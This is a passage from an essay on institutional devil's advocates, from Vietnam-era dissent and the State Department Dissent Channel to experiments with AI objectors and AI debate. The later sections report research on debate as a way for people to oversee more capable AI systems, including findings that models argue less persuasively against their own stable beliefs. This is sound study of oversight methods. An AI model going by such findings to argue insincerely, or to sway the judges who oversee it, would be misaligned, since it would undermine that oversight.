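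The test is hard to apply to real decisions because it depends on objections that nobody made, but a historian can look for signs that dissent has become ritual. The leader may have committed himself before the hearing, or be unable to name a fact that would change his mind. Years of objections may not have altered any decision. The result also depends on how narrowly one defines the decision, since an objection that fails to stop a war may still delay it or keep it smaller.

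### A dissenter everyone can live with

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and came to doubt the policy on Vietnam. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) called what happened to doubters like him the "domestication of dissenters". He thought it met the dissenters' need to stay in the group and their colleagues' need for a clear conscience. His boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admits that this gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance.

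Thomson's main example is George Ball. Once Ball began to voice doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and occasionally asked him to argue his case. Thomson assumes Ball felt he had fought for the right side. His colleagues felt they had given the doves a full hearing, and the escalation continued.

Ball's dissent was sincere. He had been a lawyer for the French government during its own war in Vietnam. According to The American Conservative's *Where Is Joe Biden’s ‘Devil’s Advocate’?*, he warned Kennedy in 1961 that the United States would have 300,000 men there within five years. His opinions had not changed, but his colleagues had turned his dissent into something close to an assigned role. Nemeth's findings suggest that the role alone may have made his objections less thought-provoking.

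Ball's hearings were less clearly a ritual. On 17 July 1965 Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defence, cabled Robert McNamara in Saigon that Johnson currently intended to approve a large increase in troops. Ball argued against the increase at the White House four days later, when Johnson had all but adopted the plan. But Ball liked to think that he had slowed the escalation somewhat, though he called himself no more than "a marginal constraint". Thomson also concedes that matters might have got worse faster without Ball.

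In a letter to a diplomats' magazine, the retired ambassador Edward Marks (2012) objected to calling Ball a dissenter. He argued that a senior official who recommends policies that others reject is simply taking part in the policy process. Marks is right that losing an argument does not show that the hearing was a sham. But Ball could have taken part in good faith while his colleagues listened mainly to reassure themselves, and Thomson describes the colleagues' behaviour.

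Thomson also explains why domesticated dissenters rarely become more troublesome. Officials value their own "effectiveness", a reputation built on training, style and connections, and they give way on one issue to keep their influence for the next.

### Phony options and respectable hearings

In the summer of 1964, Johnson asked his chief advisers for the widest possible range of options on Vietnam to consider after the election. By Thomson's account, they converged on bombing the North and presented it alongside two "phony" alternatives, one of which amounted to blowing up the world and the other to running away.

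A list padded with options that no adviser supports can mislead a president more than a single recommendation, because a president who receives one option at least knows that he has not seen the others. One way to detect the padding is to ask which adviser would choose each option if the decision were theirs. If nobody would, the option needs a real advocate or should come off the list.

Dissenters can also help a government look careful. Thomson recalls that the White House had its doubters handle critics of the Vietnam War because they were best at soothing those critics. One colleague, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson had to prepare the pamphlet *Why Vietnam* and argued unsuccessfully for a question mark after the title.

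Officials may hold a hearing so that they can cite it later in their defence. That was reportedly one reason for the last-minute review before the Abbottabad raid. A review held for this reason can still be useful, but a leader who cites it as proof of care should be able to say what the critics could have found that would have changed the decision.

### Why an expected objection carries so little information

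Bill Moyers, another Johnson aide with doubts about the war, was reportedly greeted at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone already knew what he would say. The CIA managers who opposed Colby's devil's advocate feared much the same thing.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows that the mere fact of an objection is uninformative when the objection was certain to come. As an invented example, suppose that the advisers' consensus is wrong in 50 of 1,000 decisions. A devil's advocate who always objects will object to all 1,000, so after the president hears the objection, the chance that the consensus is wrong is still 5%.

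Suppose the consensus is wrong on 50 of 1,000 decisions, and a sincere dissenter objects to 60% of those and 10% of the rest. That makes 30 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones. When the dissenter objects, the chance that the consensus is wrong therefore rises from 5% to 24%.

The assigned advocate can still be useful if the president pays attention to the argument instead of the fact that someone objected. Suppose a capable advocate finds a serious flaw in half of the bad plans and in 10% of the good ones:

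| What the president learns | How often, if the consensus is wrong | How often, if it is right | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assigned advocate objects, as always | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| A sincere dissenter objects | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| The assigned advocate finds a serious flaw | 50% | 10% | 21% |
| The assigned advocate looks hard and finds none | 50% | 90% | 3% |

An assigned advocate therefore informs the president only through the content of the argument. In the border case, the president learns nothing from the legal adviser's opposition after ordering it, but the fact that the neighbour is mining its own side of the border matters a great deal whoever points it out. A weak attack is also informative if the advocate was capable and really tried.

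By the same arithmetic, Ball's objections became less informative. When he first objected, his colleagues learned that a well-informed under secretary thought the policy was wrong. Once they expected him to object at every meeting, they could learn more only from a new fact or argument.

Even the sincere dissenter in the example is usually wrong, since 95 of the 125 objections are to sound plans. A minister who keeps count will notice this and may stop reading the objections. That would be a mistake when a war is at stake, because a 24% chance of a disastrous error easily justifies two days of checking.

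Israel's experience in 1973 shows how a false alarm can lead people to discount later warnings. That spring the army's chief of staff took the risk of war more seriously than military intelligence did and put the army on a costly alert. When no war came, the analysts who had called it unlikely gained credibility, and they were still calling it unlikely in October. Israel's control department later faced the same problem permanently, because it has to oppose even sound estimates.

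### The promoter of the faith

The Catholic Church's devil's advocate was better protected against becoming a ritual than most later versions. The office, officially called promoter of the faith, dates from the sixteenth century. When supporters of a dead Catholic asked the Church to declare that person a saint, the promoter wrote out the objections. He suggested natural explanations for reported miracles and selfish motives for apparently holy acts. The supporters' lawyer had to answer in writing, and the cardinals who advised the pope read both sides. No important step was valid without the promoter's participation.

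Prospero Lambertini, who was promoter of the faith, or devil's advocate, from 1708 to 1728, raised objections to the case of Joseph of Cupertino, a friar whom witnesses claimed to have seen levitate. He later wrote that witnesses of unquestionable integrity had testified to the levitation. In 1753, as Pope Benedict XIV, he beatified Joseph, which is the last stage before sainthood. Lambertini treated his objections as questions that evidence could answer. However, one famous case cannot show how often a promoter stopped a candidate.

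In 1983 Pope John Paul II replaced the trial with something closer to historical research. An official called a relator now supervises a study of the candidate's life, which is supposed to include the unfavourable evidence. The promoter of the faith still exists, but his job is now to chair the theologians who assess the study rather than to argue against the candidate.

John Paul went on to declare 482 saints, more than all the popes of the previous four centuries together. It is tempting to conclude that the Church lowered its standards when it gave up its devil's advocate, but there are several other explanations:

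- The Church also asked for fewer miracles and let cases begin much sooner after a candidate's death.
- John Paul wanted saints from more countries and more walks of life, and he had the final say.
- Three groups of martyrs account for 340 of the 482: 103 from Korea, 117 from Vietnam and 120 from China. The Church had already beatified nearly all of them before 1983, when the old promoter was still at work.

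Without those three groups the total is 142, or about five a year. That is still a large number for one pope, but a devil's advocate could hardly have changed the outcome for the 340 people in those groups. A rise in approvals also does not prove that the decisions got worse, because no one outside the Church can check who is a saint. A better test of the promoter's influence would be to compare the proportion of cases that failed at each stage before and after 1983.

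The Church's hearing for Christopher Hitchens was closer to a ritual. John Paul had already waived the usual five-year wait for Mother Teresa, so his support was clear before Hitchens spoke. Yet the outcome still depended on a cure with no medical explanation. Hitchens could attack her reputation, but a critic with good evidence about the cure might have stopped the case.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

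Ball left office in 1966, and younger diplomats who shared his view of the war wanted a safer way to say so. In November 1970 more than 50 of them signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia. It leaked, and President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire them. The State Department did not fire them, and in February 1971 it gave its officers a formal right to submit dissenting statements.

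According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, the first detailed instructions, from November 1971, did not require anyone to act on a dissent. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected and asked for an office that would respond to each dissent. The department officially created the Dissent Channel in April 1972 and put its policy planning staff in charge.

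The task force whose report led to the channel had also recommended an adversary system at various levels of the department, as George noted in his 1972 article. It called the lack of any system for challenging policy a major weakness. An adversary system would have brought objections into the meetings where officials were making policy, whereas a diplomat using the channel writes a letter, often after senior officials have made up their minds.

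The State Department's rules for dissent are generous on paper. Its *Dissent Channel* (1998) promises "serious, high-level review and response". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the planning staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to reply substantively. The rules also forbid reprisals against the dissenter.

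Few people use the State Department's Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, with an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017 and a record of 33 in 1977. The department had about 25,000 American foreign and civil service employees in 2017, so nine messages a year is roughly one for every 2,800 employees. Such low use is not necessarily a bad sign, since diplomats are supposed to try meetings and ordinary memos first.

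Opinions differ on whether dissent messages work. The Congressional Research Service judges that they may rarely affect policy. In the best-known message, a 1971 telegram, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and his staff condemned the Pakistani army's killings. Nixon did not change his policy, and his administration had Blood reassigned to Washington. Messages about the Iraq war, Syria in 2016 and the 2017 ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries did not appear to shift policy either, although nearly 1,000 people reportedly signed the one about the ban.

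Berndt and Holzer answer that dissents sent through the channel have started policy reviews, changed the timing of decisions and led bureaus to ask for other views. Holzer had helped to run the channel, and the recent examples are classified, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. But the more sceptical judgment has a weakness too, because it rests on the few messages that became public. Dissenters are probably more likely to leak a message that their superiors dismissed than one that persuaded them.

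The one apparent success on the Congressional Research Service's list is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which has been credited as an impetus for the Dayton peace agreement of 1995. The channel's own contribution is hard to isolate because the message leaked and the agreement came three years later. Public pressure may have had more effect than sending the message to the secretary.

Leaks also have drawbacks. *Speaking Out*, a column from the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, describes officials who cite leaked dissent cables from President Trump's first term as evidence that diplomats are disloyal. Leaders can ignore a secret message without consequence, but a leak gives them a reason to distrust the next one.

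The channel's standing has fallen sharply since 2021, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that he read and answered every message. The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026) reports that ten officers submitted a cable in March 2025 against the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and credits the cable with prompting questions in Congress. But one of its authors, Eric Burkett, called it apparently fruitless, and another, Andrea Capellán, said that the secretary of state had publicly denied its existence. *AFSA Honors RIFed AID Staff for Constructive Dissent* (Murphy, 2025) quotes a signer who had feared for his job and then lost it anyway. Another signer told Murphy that they had expected budget cuts but also a dialogue, which they never got.

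When the authors received an award for the cable, the presenter said that dissent can serve "as a marker" even if it brings no change (USAID Alumni Association, *Rivkin Award Presentation 2025*, 2025). That is a good reason for a diplomat to write, since the record may matter to a later Congress or to the diplomat's own conscience, but such a marker is little help to a leader who wants to avoid a mistake.

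The channel still exists. A rule that the State Department (2026) issued in January exempts its messages from the review that covers employees' public statements. However, AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets* (2025), which summarises a New York Times report, says that training for new employees no longer covers it. In AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), based on 1,061 responses from serving diplomats, some said that reports from the field had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. AFSA, the diplomats' union, opposes the administration's changes, and unhappy members may have been more likely to respond. Still, these complaints point to a different danger from the one Thomson described. Johnson's circle made its dissenters comfortable, but frightened diplomats may not object at all, even as a ritual.

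### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Giving critics independent access to the evidence has the best support of the usual proposals for keeping dissent from becoming a ritual. Stasser and Titus's groups and the groups that chose a pilot both did far better when every member had all the information. Neither study tested a devil's advocate's access directly, but the Bayes example supports the same conclusion. An advocate without the satellite photographs will find about as many apparent flaws in good plans as in bad ones, so the president will learn nothing from them.

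A duty to reply in writing has a longer history but a mixed record. The Dissent Channel has had one for decades, with little visible effect on policy. One problem is that it allows sixty working days, or twelve weeks, for a reply, while the president in the border case has to decide within one week. The old procedure for declaring saints was stronger because the case could not move forward until the supporters had answered. For its gravest decisions, a government could likewise require the officials who wrote the plan to reply before the president chooses, and to name the evidence that would change their minds. No experiment has shown that this improves decisions, but it would at least make a ritual easier to spot.

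Replacing the critic every six months would give colleagues less time to get used to them, which is the problem Thomson describes. But familiarity is not the main problem, because the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments were new to their groups and still stimulated less thought than sincere dissenters. Rotation also loses knowledge. Replacing Ball in 1965 would have removed the person who had watched the French fail. Practice is another small reason to let critics stay, since the middle managers in Schweiger's experiment did better as they gained experience with the conflict methods.

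The Bayes example supports using a critic selectively, but only if the critic's doubts determine when an objection appears. A critic who may say "I looked and found nothing serious" is more informative than one who must always object. If managers decide which plans the critic reviews, they can steer the critic towards safe subjects. An agency could instead let the critic choose some plans and draw others by lot. This proposal is a reasonable inference from the arithmetic, but nobody has yet shown that it works in a government.

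Scoring objections afterwards could show whether the other safeguards improve decisions, though it would not itself improve any single decision. The score should record how likely the critic thought failure was, whether the plan changed in response, and what happened. A simple count of who was right is not enough, since even the useful dissenter in the example is wrong three times out of four. Scoring could start with the Dissent Channel, because the department has declassified many messages that are at least 35 years old. Berndt and Holzer find some of them prescient, such as those on Mobutu's rule in Zaire and on the Ríos Montt government in Guatemala, but a fair score would also have to count the warnings that came to nothing.

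## Do people decide better after hearing AI advocates?

Israel's control department had a handful of people to criticise everything that military intelligence wrote, but a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an objection to any paper within minutes. Researchers have tested two ways of using these models to organise disagreement. In one, an AI joins a group of people and objects when they seem to be agreeing too soon. In the other, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Both have helped people find right answers in some experiments, but the gains are less certain than the headline figures make them look.

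### An AI objector in the group

In Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment, 46 of the 138 groups worked unaided, and 32.6% of them unanimously chose the right candidate. The other 92 groups had help from an AI system, which wrote to the whole group in half of them and to each member privately in the other half. In each condition, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) chose the right candidate.

The system checked the chat every ten seconds. When someone had posted, OpenAI's model GPT-5 scored three possible messages from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, or an objection. The score for an objection rose when all three people agreed quickly without looking at alternatives. It fell when they were already disagreeing, had just started, or had recently received an objection. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message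 in fewer than 75 words. An objection named the group's favourite, picked a rival candidate and gave strong reasons for choosing the rival. If anyone posted in the meantime, the system discarded its message and started again.

Unlike Israel's control department, the AI system did not have to object every time. It objected when the group had agreed quickly. It did not know the candidates' ratings, so its objections did not depend on whether the group was wrong. People who understood this would learn something about their discussion from an objection, but nothing new about the candidates.

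This experiment can't show how much the objections helped, because the AI also gave summaries and nudges. Nearly everyone with AI help saw a summary. With the private version, 56% of participants saw an objection and 22% saw a nudge, while with the group version, 76% saw an objection and 59% saw a nudge. To isolate the effect of the objections, researchers would need to give some groups only objections.

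A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the right candidate, so a two-to-one split in that candidate's favour was a failure. Groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they wrote nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from helping people to agree, even though the system includes a devil's advocate.

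The detailed results offer weak evidence of this. In 19 groups, no member had seen enough evidence by the end of the chat to clearly favour the right candidate. Six of the 11 groups with AI help chose that candidate anyway, compared with one of the eight without it. The numbers are very small, but better sharing of facts can't explain those six successes.

A president who decides alone does not need unanimity and would care more about which facts came up. Groups using the shared AI system did modestly better on this, mentioning 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups with private assistants mentioned 1.9, which is not clearly different from the result for unaided groups.

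### When people hear the facts and ignore them

A larger experiment suggests that getting more facts into the discussion may not be enough to improve decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five each chose a city to host a sporting event. The task was another hidden profile, so members had to pool their facts to find the best city. Some groups had a facilitator run by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It wrote every 90 seconds, encouraged quiet members to contribute and kept a tally of pros and cons, but it had no instruction to object.

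Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups did. Yet only 23% of the groups with AI help chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting the good and bad facts that came up would have led 63% of the groups with AI help to the best city. But their choices depended more on what they heard about their original favourite than on what they heard about the alternatives.

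A devil's advocate might help at this step by making people compare their favourite with a rival. But objections may not explain why Córdova's groups improved and Alsobay's did not, because Alsobay's task was harder in at least two ways. All five members of Alsobay's groups started out favouring the same wrong city, whereas in each of Córdova's groups one person's information pointed to the right candidate. Groups with such a member did far better in Schulz-Hardt's pilot experiment. Córdova's participants also knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, while Alsobay's had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered.

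### Helping a junior member disagree

An AI objector could also help someone who disagrees but is afraid to speak. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested this with 12 groups of four people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group had two tasks: choosing a team leader and choosing a contractor. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. In one task, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

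The juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and the seniors' rose from 5.7 to 6.2. One junior liked no longer being the only person with a different opinion. However, the juniors did not feel significantly safer disagreeing, and one senior admitted ignoring the AI system more as the discussion went on. Neither task had a right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the groups decided better.

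The same research team then tested having an AI system pass on the junior's own objections. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 groups, apparently including the original 12, since some of the average scores and interview remarks match. In half of the groups, the junior could write privately to the system, which reworded the objection and posted it as its own. The system also posted counterarguments it had generated itself, so the seniors could not tell where any objection came from.

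This was meant to protect the juniors, but it lowered their sense of safety, which averaged 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 for juniors without any AI system. Some saw the seniors dismiss their ideas and were discouraged. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Nemeth's findings would predict this, because the AI system hid the person who had chosen to object.

Across the experiment, the final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, and the AI counterarguments largely did not change those decisions. So the AI devil's advocate made juniors happier with decisions they mostly did not influence. This resembles the domestication of dissenters that Thomson saw in Johnson's White House.

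### Several AI advisers who may disagree

A leader could also ask several AI systems the same question without telling any of them to object, much as governments use competing analytic teams. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a simple prediction program that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

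People did better with three advisers than with one, but having five didn't help any further. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

When one adviser dissents, the decision-maker should be less confident. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time, but a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time. Real AI systems often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reliable than in this example. But people can overreact to disagreement. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams relied too little on the AI systems' advice when the systems disagreed.

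If a leader tells two AI systems to argue opposite sides, the leader can learn only from the content of their arguments, as with the assigned advocate in the Bayes example.

### Two AI advocates and one human judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Its proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer the researchers assigned and the judge can question the system.

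The newest large test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. People chose a statement, read the debate, and chose again.

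Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read the debate. In a separate group that had a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The experiment included 507 people across five conditions, but the debate group had only about 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it.

Carro and colleagues also balanced the judges' starting beliefs. Before asking about a specific statement, they asked about the wider subject, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed. Someone who thinks they never did is more likely to accept a false statement about how the US government treated them in the 1970s. In each condition, about half the judges held the true general belief and half the false one. This lets the researchers see whether debate corrects judges who start out wrong and whether it misleads those who start out right. If nearly all the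 judges had started out wrong, almost any change in their beliefs would have looked like an improvement.

Even with this balance, the debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two statements. If the debate had only confused these judges and left them guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, just 7.6 points below their final score of 57.6%. With 92 people, that final score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 67%, so on its own it is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the final scores after debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

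Results from the other conditions make it more likely that debate has a small but real benefit. Carro and colleagues had four groups read debates, and 54% to 63% of each group then chose the true statement. One of those groups answered a new question on the same subject instead of the one debated, and 58.4% got it right. Debate probably helps, but a leader who relied on one such reader would still be wrong about two times in five.

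### People with strong beliefs about COVID-19

The statements in Carro's experiment were obscure, so few people probably cared much about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

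| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. They emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most, but they are comparing it with consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the latter was not statistically significant.

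Debate helped both sides equally, which is the more encouraging result for a leader with divided advisers. Mainstream judges who were already right switched to a wrong answer in only 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

The judges were still overconfident. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would have scored 0.25, so the judges' confidence ratings were slightly more useful than no opinion after debate and less useful after consultancy.

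### Is one honest adviser better than two advocates?

Consultancy is easy for debate to beat because the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time. An ordinary AI adviser would normally give the answer it rates most likely, and on many subjects it would be right much more than half the time.

In Rahman's detailed results, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer, but in only 37% when it argued for the wrong one. As a rough comparison, if judges responded the same way to an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time (0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%), which is better than the 70% they reached after debates. The two methods would do equally well if the single adviser were right about 70% of the time.

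Debate is most useful when a leader has good reason to doubt a single AI adviser or cannot tell how reliable it is. This is often the case when the question is hard or the adviser has an interest in the answer. For a routine factual question that AI systems usually get right, a debate may make the answer worse by giving the wrong side a capable advocate.

### Votes, discussions and AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. They took the majority answer of people who had judged debates separately as the group's decision. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest human accuracy in the experiment.

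This is close to what we would expect from a majority of three people who are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, which would be right about 61% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy. In the groups that discussed the question after reading the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A president who tried AI debate could therefore ask each adviser to write down a verdict and a confidence level independently before any discussion.

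It would be cheaper still to let an AI system judge the debate. Carro and colleagues tried this with models that they considered weaker than the debaters:

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

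Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. Most of the AI judges could probably get many of the facts right without a debate, so a debate could add little and might lead them to change a right answer to a wrong one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better. Rahman and colleagues had more success when they told AI judges to imitate particular people's backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions.

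Like people on committees, AI judges on panels sometimes gave up right answers when they were in the minority. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a false belief about the subject and others a true one, then had them discuss the debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up right answers less often (19%) than wrong ones (26%). The mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the choice of models may not fully explain the difference. Still, a government that wants several AI opinions should not simply run the same system several times.

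### How different is this from a decision in office?

The debate experiments all used questions whose answers the researchers knew. Most executive decisions have no such answer when the leader makes them. In the border case, "send monitors" is neither true nor false, and nobody can look up whether it will work. But the plan to send soldiers rests on a factual claim, that the neighbour is bluffing. A president could have two AI advocates debate that claim and leave the choice of policy to the ministers. This would be closer to what the experiments tested, though nobody could check the verdict until later, if ever.

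The exchanges were also very short. Carro's debaters wrote at most 600 words between them, and half of Córdova's discussions lasted less than eight minutes. The custodian in the border case needed a week, mainly to find and check new evidence. A longer AI debate might uncover more errors, or it might overwhelm the judge with arguments that are hard to follow.

The judges had almost nothing at stake. Córdova's participants could earn an extra $1.50 each for a correct unanimous choice. None of the judges had publicly committed to a position, such as promising troops to an ally, and none needed the losing side's help afterwards. Rahman's sceptics come closest to leaders with a position to defend, and their improvement is a good sign, but they could change their minds about masks in private.

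Debate might suit a government because departments usually know things that the president does not. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, debate has done better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, it has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly. AI advocates would know what the departments know only if someone gave them the papers, so both sides would need to see the defence ministry's photographs.

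### Where organisations already use AI advocates

The clearest example from a public body is GIC, which invests money for the state of Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *Sovereign Fund GIC Uses AI ‘Devil’s Advocate’ for Dealmaking* (2025) describes a "Virtual Investment Committee" and an "Agentic Devil's Advocate" chatbot, which GIC showed in a video in July 2025. About an hour after staff upload material on a proposed investment, the system produces a summary of the main issues and sample questions to ask. Mothership (2025), a Singaporean news site, called the virtual committee member a prototype. GIC now lists it among its first AI tools and says it evaluates and challenges investment proposals.

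None of these accounts describes a deal that GIC changed or dropped because of the system. GIC is well placed to find out whether the system helps, because investments eventually make or lose money. It could use the devil's advocate on a random half of its smaller proposals, then compare the committee's decisions and the later returns between the two halves.

Company boards have tried similar things, mostly informally. *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, describes how a European family company almost 200 years old used AI to question its board's answers on two major decisions, without giving it a vote. The account comes from Brandon Hutcheson, an adviser who took part, so it is not independent. *Inside the quirky new ways boards are using AI*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, describes directors who rehearse a discussion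 by having an AI system play different stakeholders.

An executive at Markup AI built a "fantasy board" from 5,000-word profiles of real people, according to Business Chief's *Can AI Really Create the Perfect Board of Directors?* He shows it draft board papers before sending them to the actual board. This may catch weak arguments early. It could also help an executive prepare answers to every objection before the real directors think of them.

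*OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for public policy in which a user argues with simulated experts, stakeholders or devil's advocates. The user can challenge or revise any argument, and the system then applies fixed rules to determine whether the surviving arguments favour goals such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. One of its designers works at the United Nations University, but it is a research project, not an example of a government taking advice from AI advocates.

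None of these examples involves a cabinet, a ministry or an intelligence service. This is only weak evidence that such bodies do not use AI advocates, since they rarely publish how they reach decisions. But for now, the case for using AI advocates in government is based on experiments with strangers and on the accounts of investors and company directors who like the idea.

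## Which failures of human advocacy would AI advisers share?

The failures of human advocates are well documented, and most have a known cause, such as fear for their careers or reliance on the same briefings. An AI adviser that lacks the cause may avoid the failure, or it may fail in the same way for a different reason.

Suppose the president in the border case has two AI advocates, one arguing for soldiers and one for monitors.

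### Does it matter that they don't mean it?

An official may argue badly for a plan he dislikes. An AI system can have this problem only if it has something like views of its own. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for such views in four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

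The researchers started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each model every question five times, then reworded it and asked again. They dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145, and counted each model's stable answer as its belief. They admit that this is a thin definition of belief, but it let them check whether a model later argued for the answer it would otherwise give.

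The models then debated one another in pairs, with three turns each of about 200 words, and an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own stable answer. The researchers also had GPT-5 rate pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question. It tended to rate the argument against the model's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though the models had been less persuasive when arguing against their beliefs.

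Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, as it does in people, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the two sides were not equally easy to defend. One question, for example, was whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he lacks. Anyone defending the lie has the harder case, whatever they believe, and may need a more elaborate argument.

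The judge was also a language model and probably shared many of the debaters' views. On a typical question, about 85% of its debate verdicts favoured the same side, whoever was arguing for it. The debaters may have done well when defending their own beliefs mainly because the judge shared those beliefs. A better test would compare how well two equally skilled models defend the same side when only one of them believes it.

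The other problem is that listeners in Nemeth's experiments discounted a critic they knew was playing a role. A direct test for AI would show people the same words twice, once as the system's own conclusion and once as a side it had been told to take. The experiments on AI advocates did not make that comparison, and the indirect evidence is mixed. At least one senior member of Lee's groups came to ignore the AI critic. But people who read debates between two AI systems became more accurate, even though they could see that one side had to be wrong.

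The number of advocates may explain the difference. If the defence minister sincerely supports the soldiers and an AI system attacks the plan on instruction, the president can discount the attack and keep the minister's view. If both sides have AI advocates, the president may discount both equally and still compare them. This inference favours using AI advocates in pairs.

### Two copies with the same blind spot

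Human advisers often miss the same option because they read the same briefings and talk to one another.

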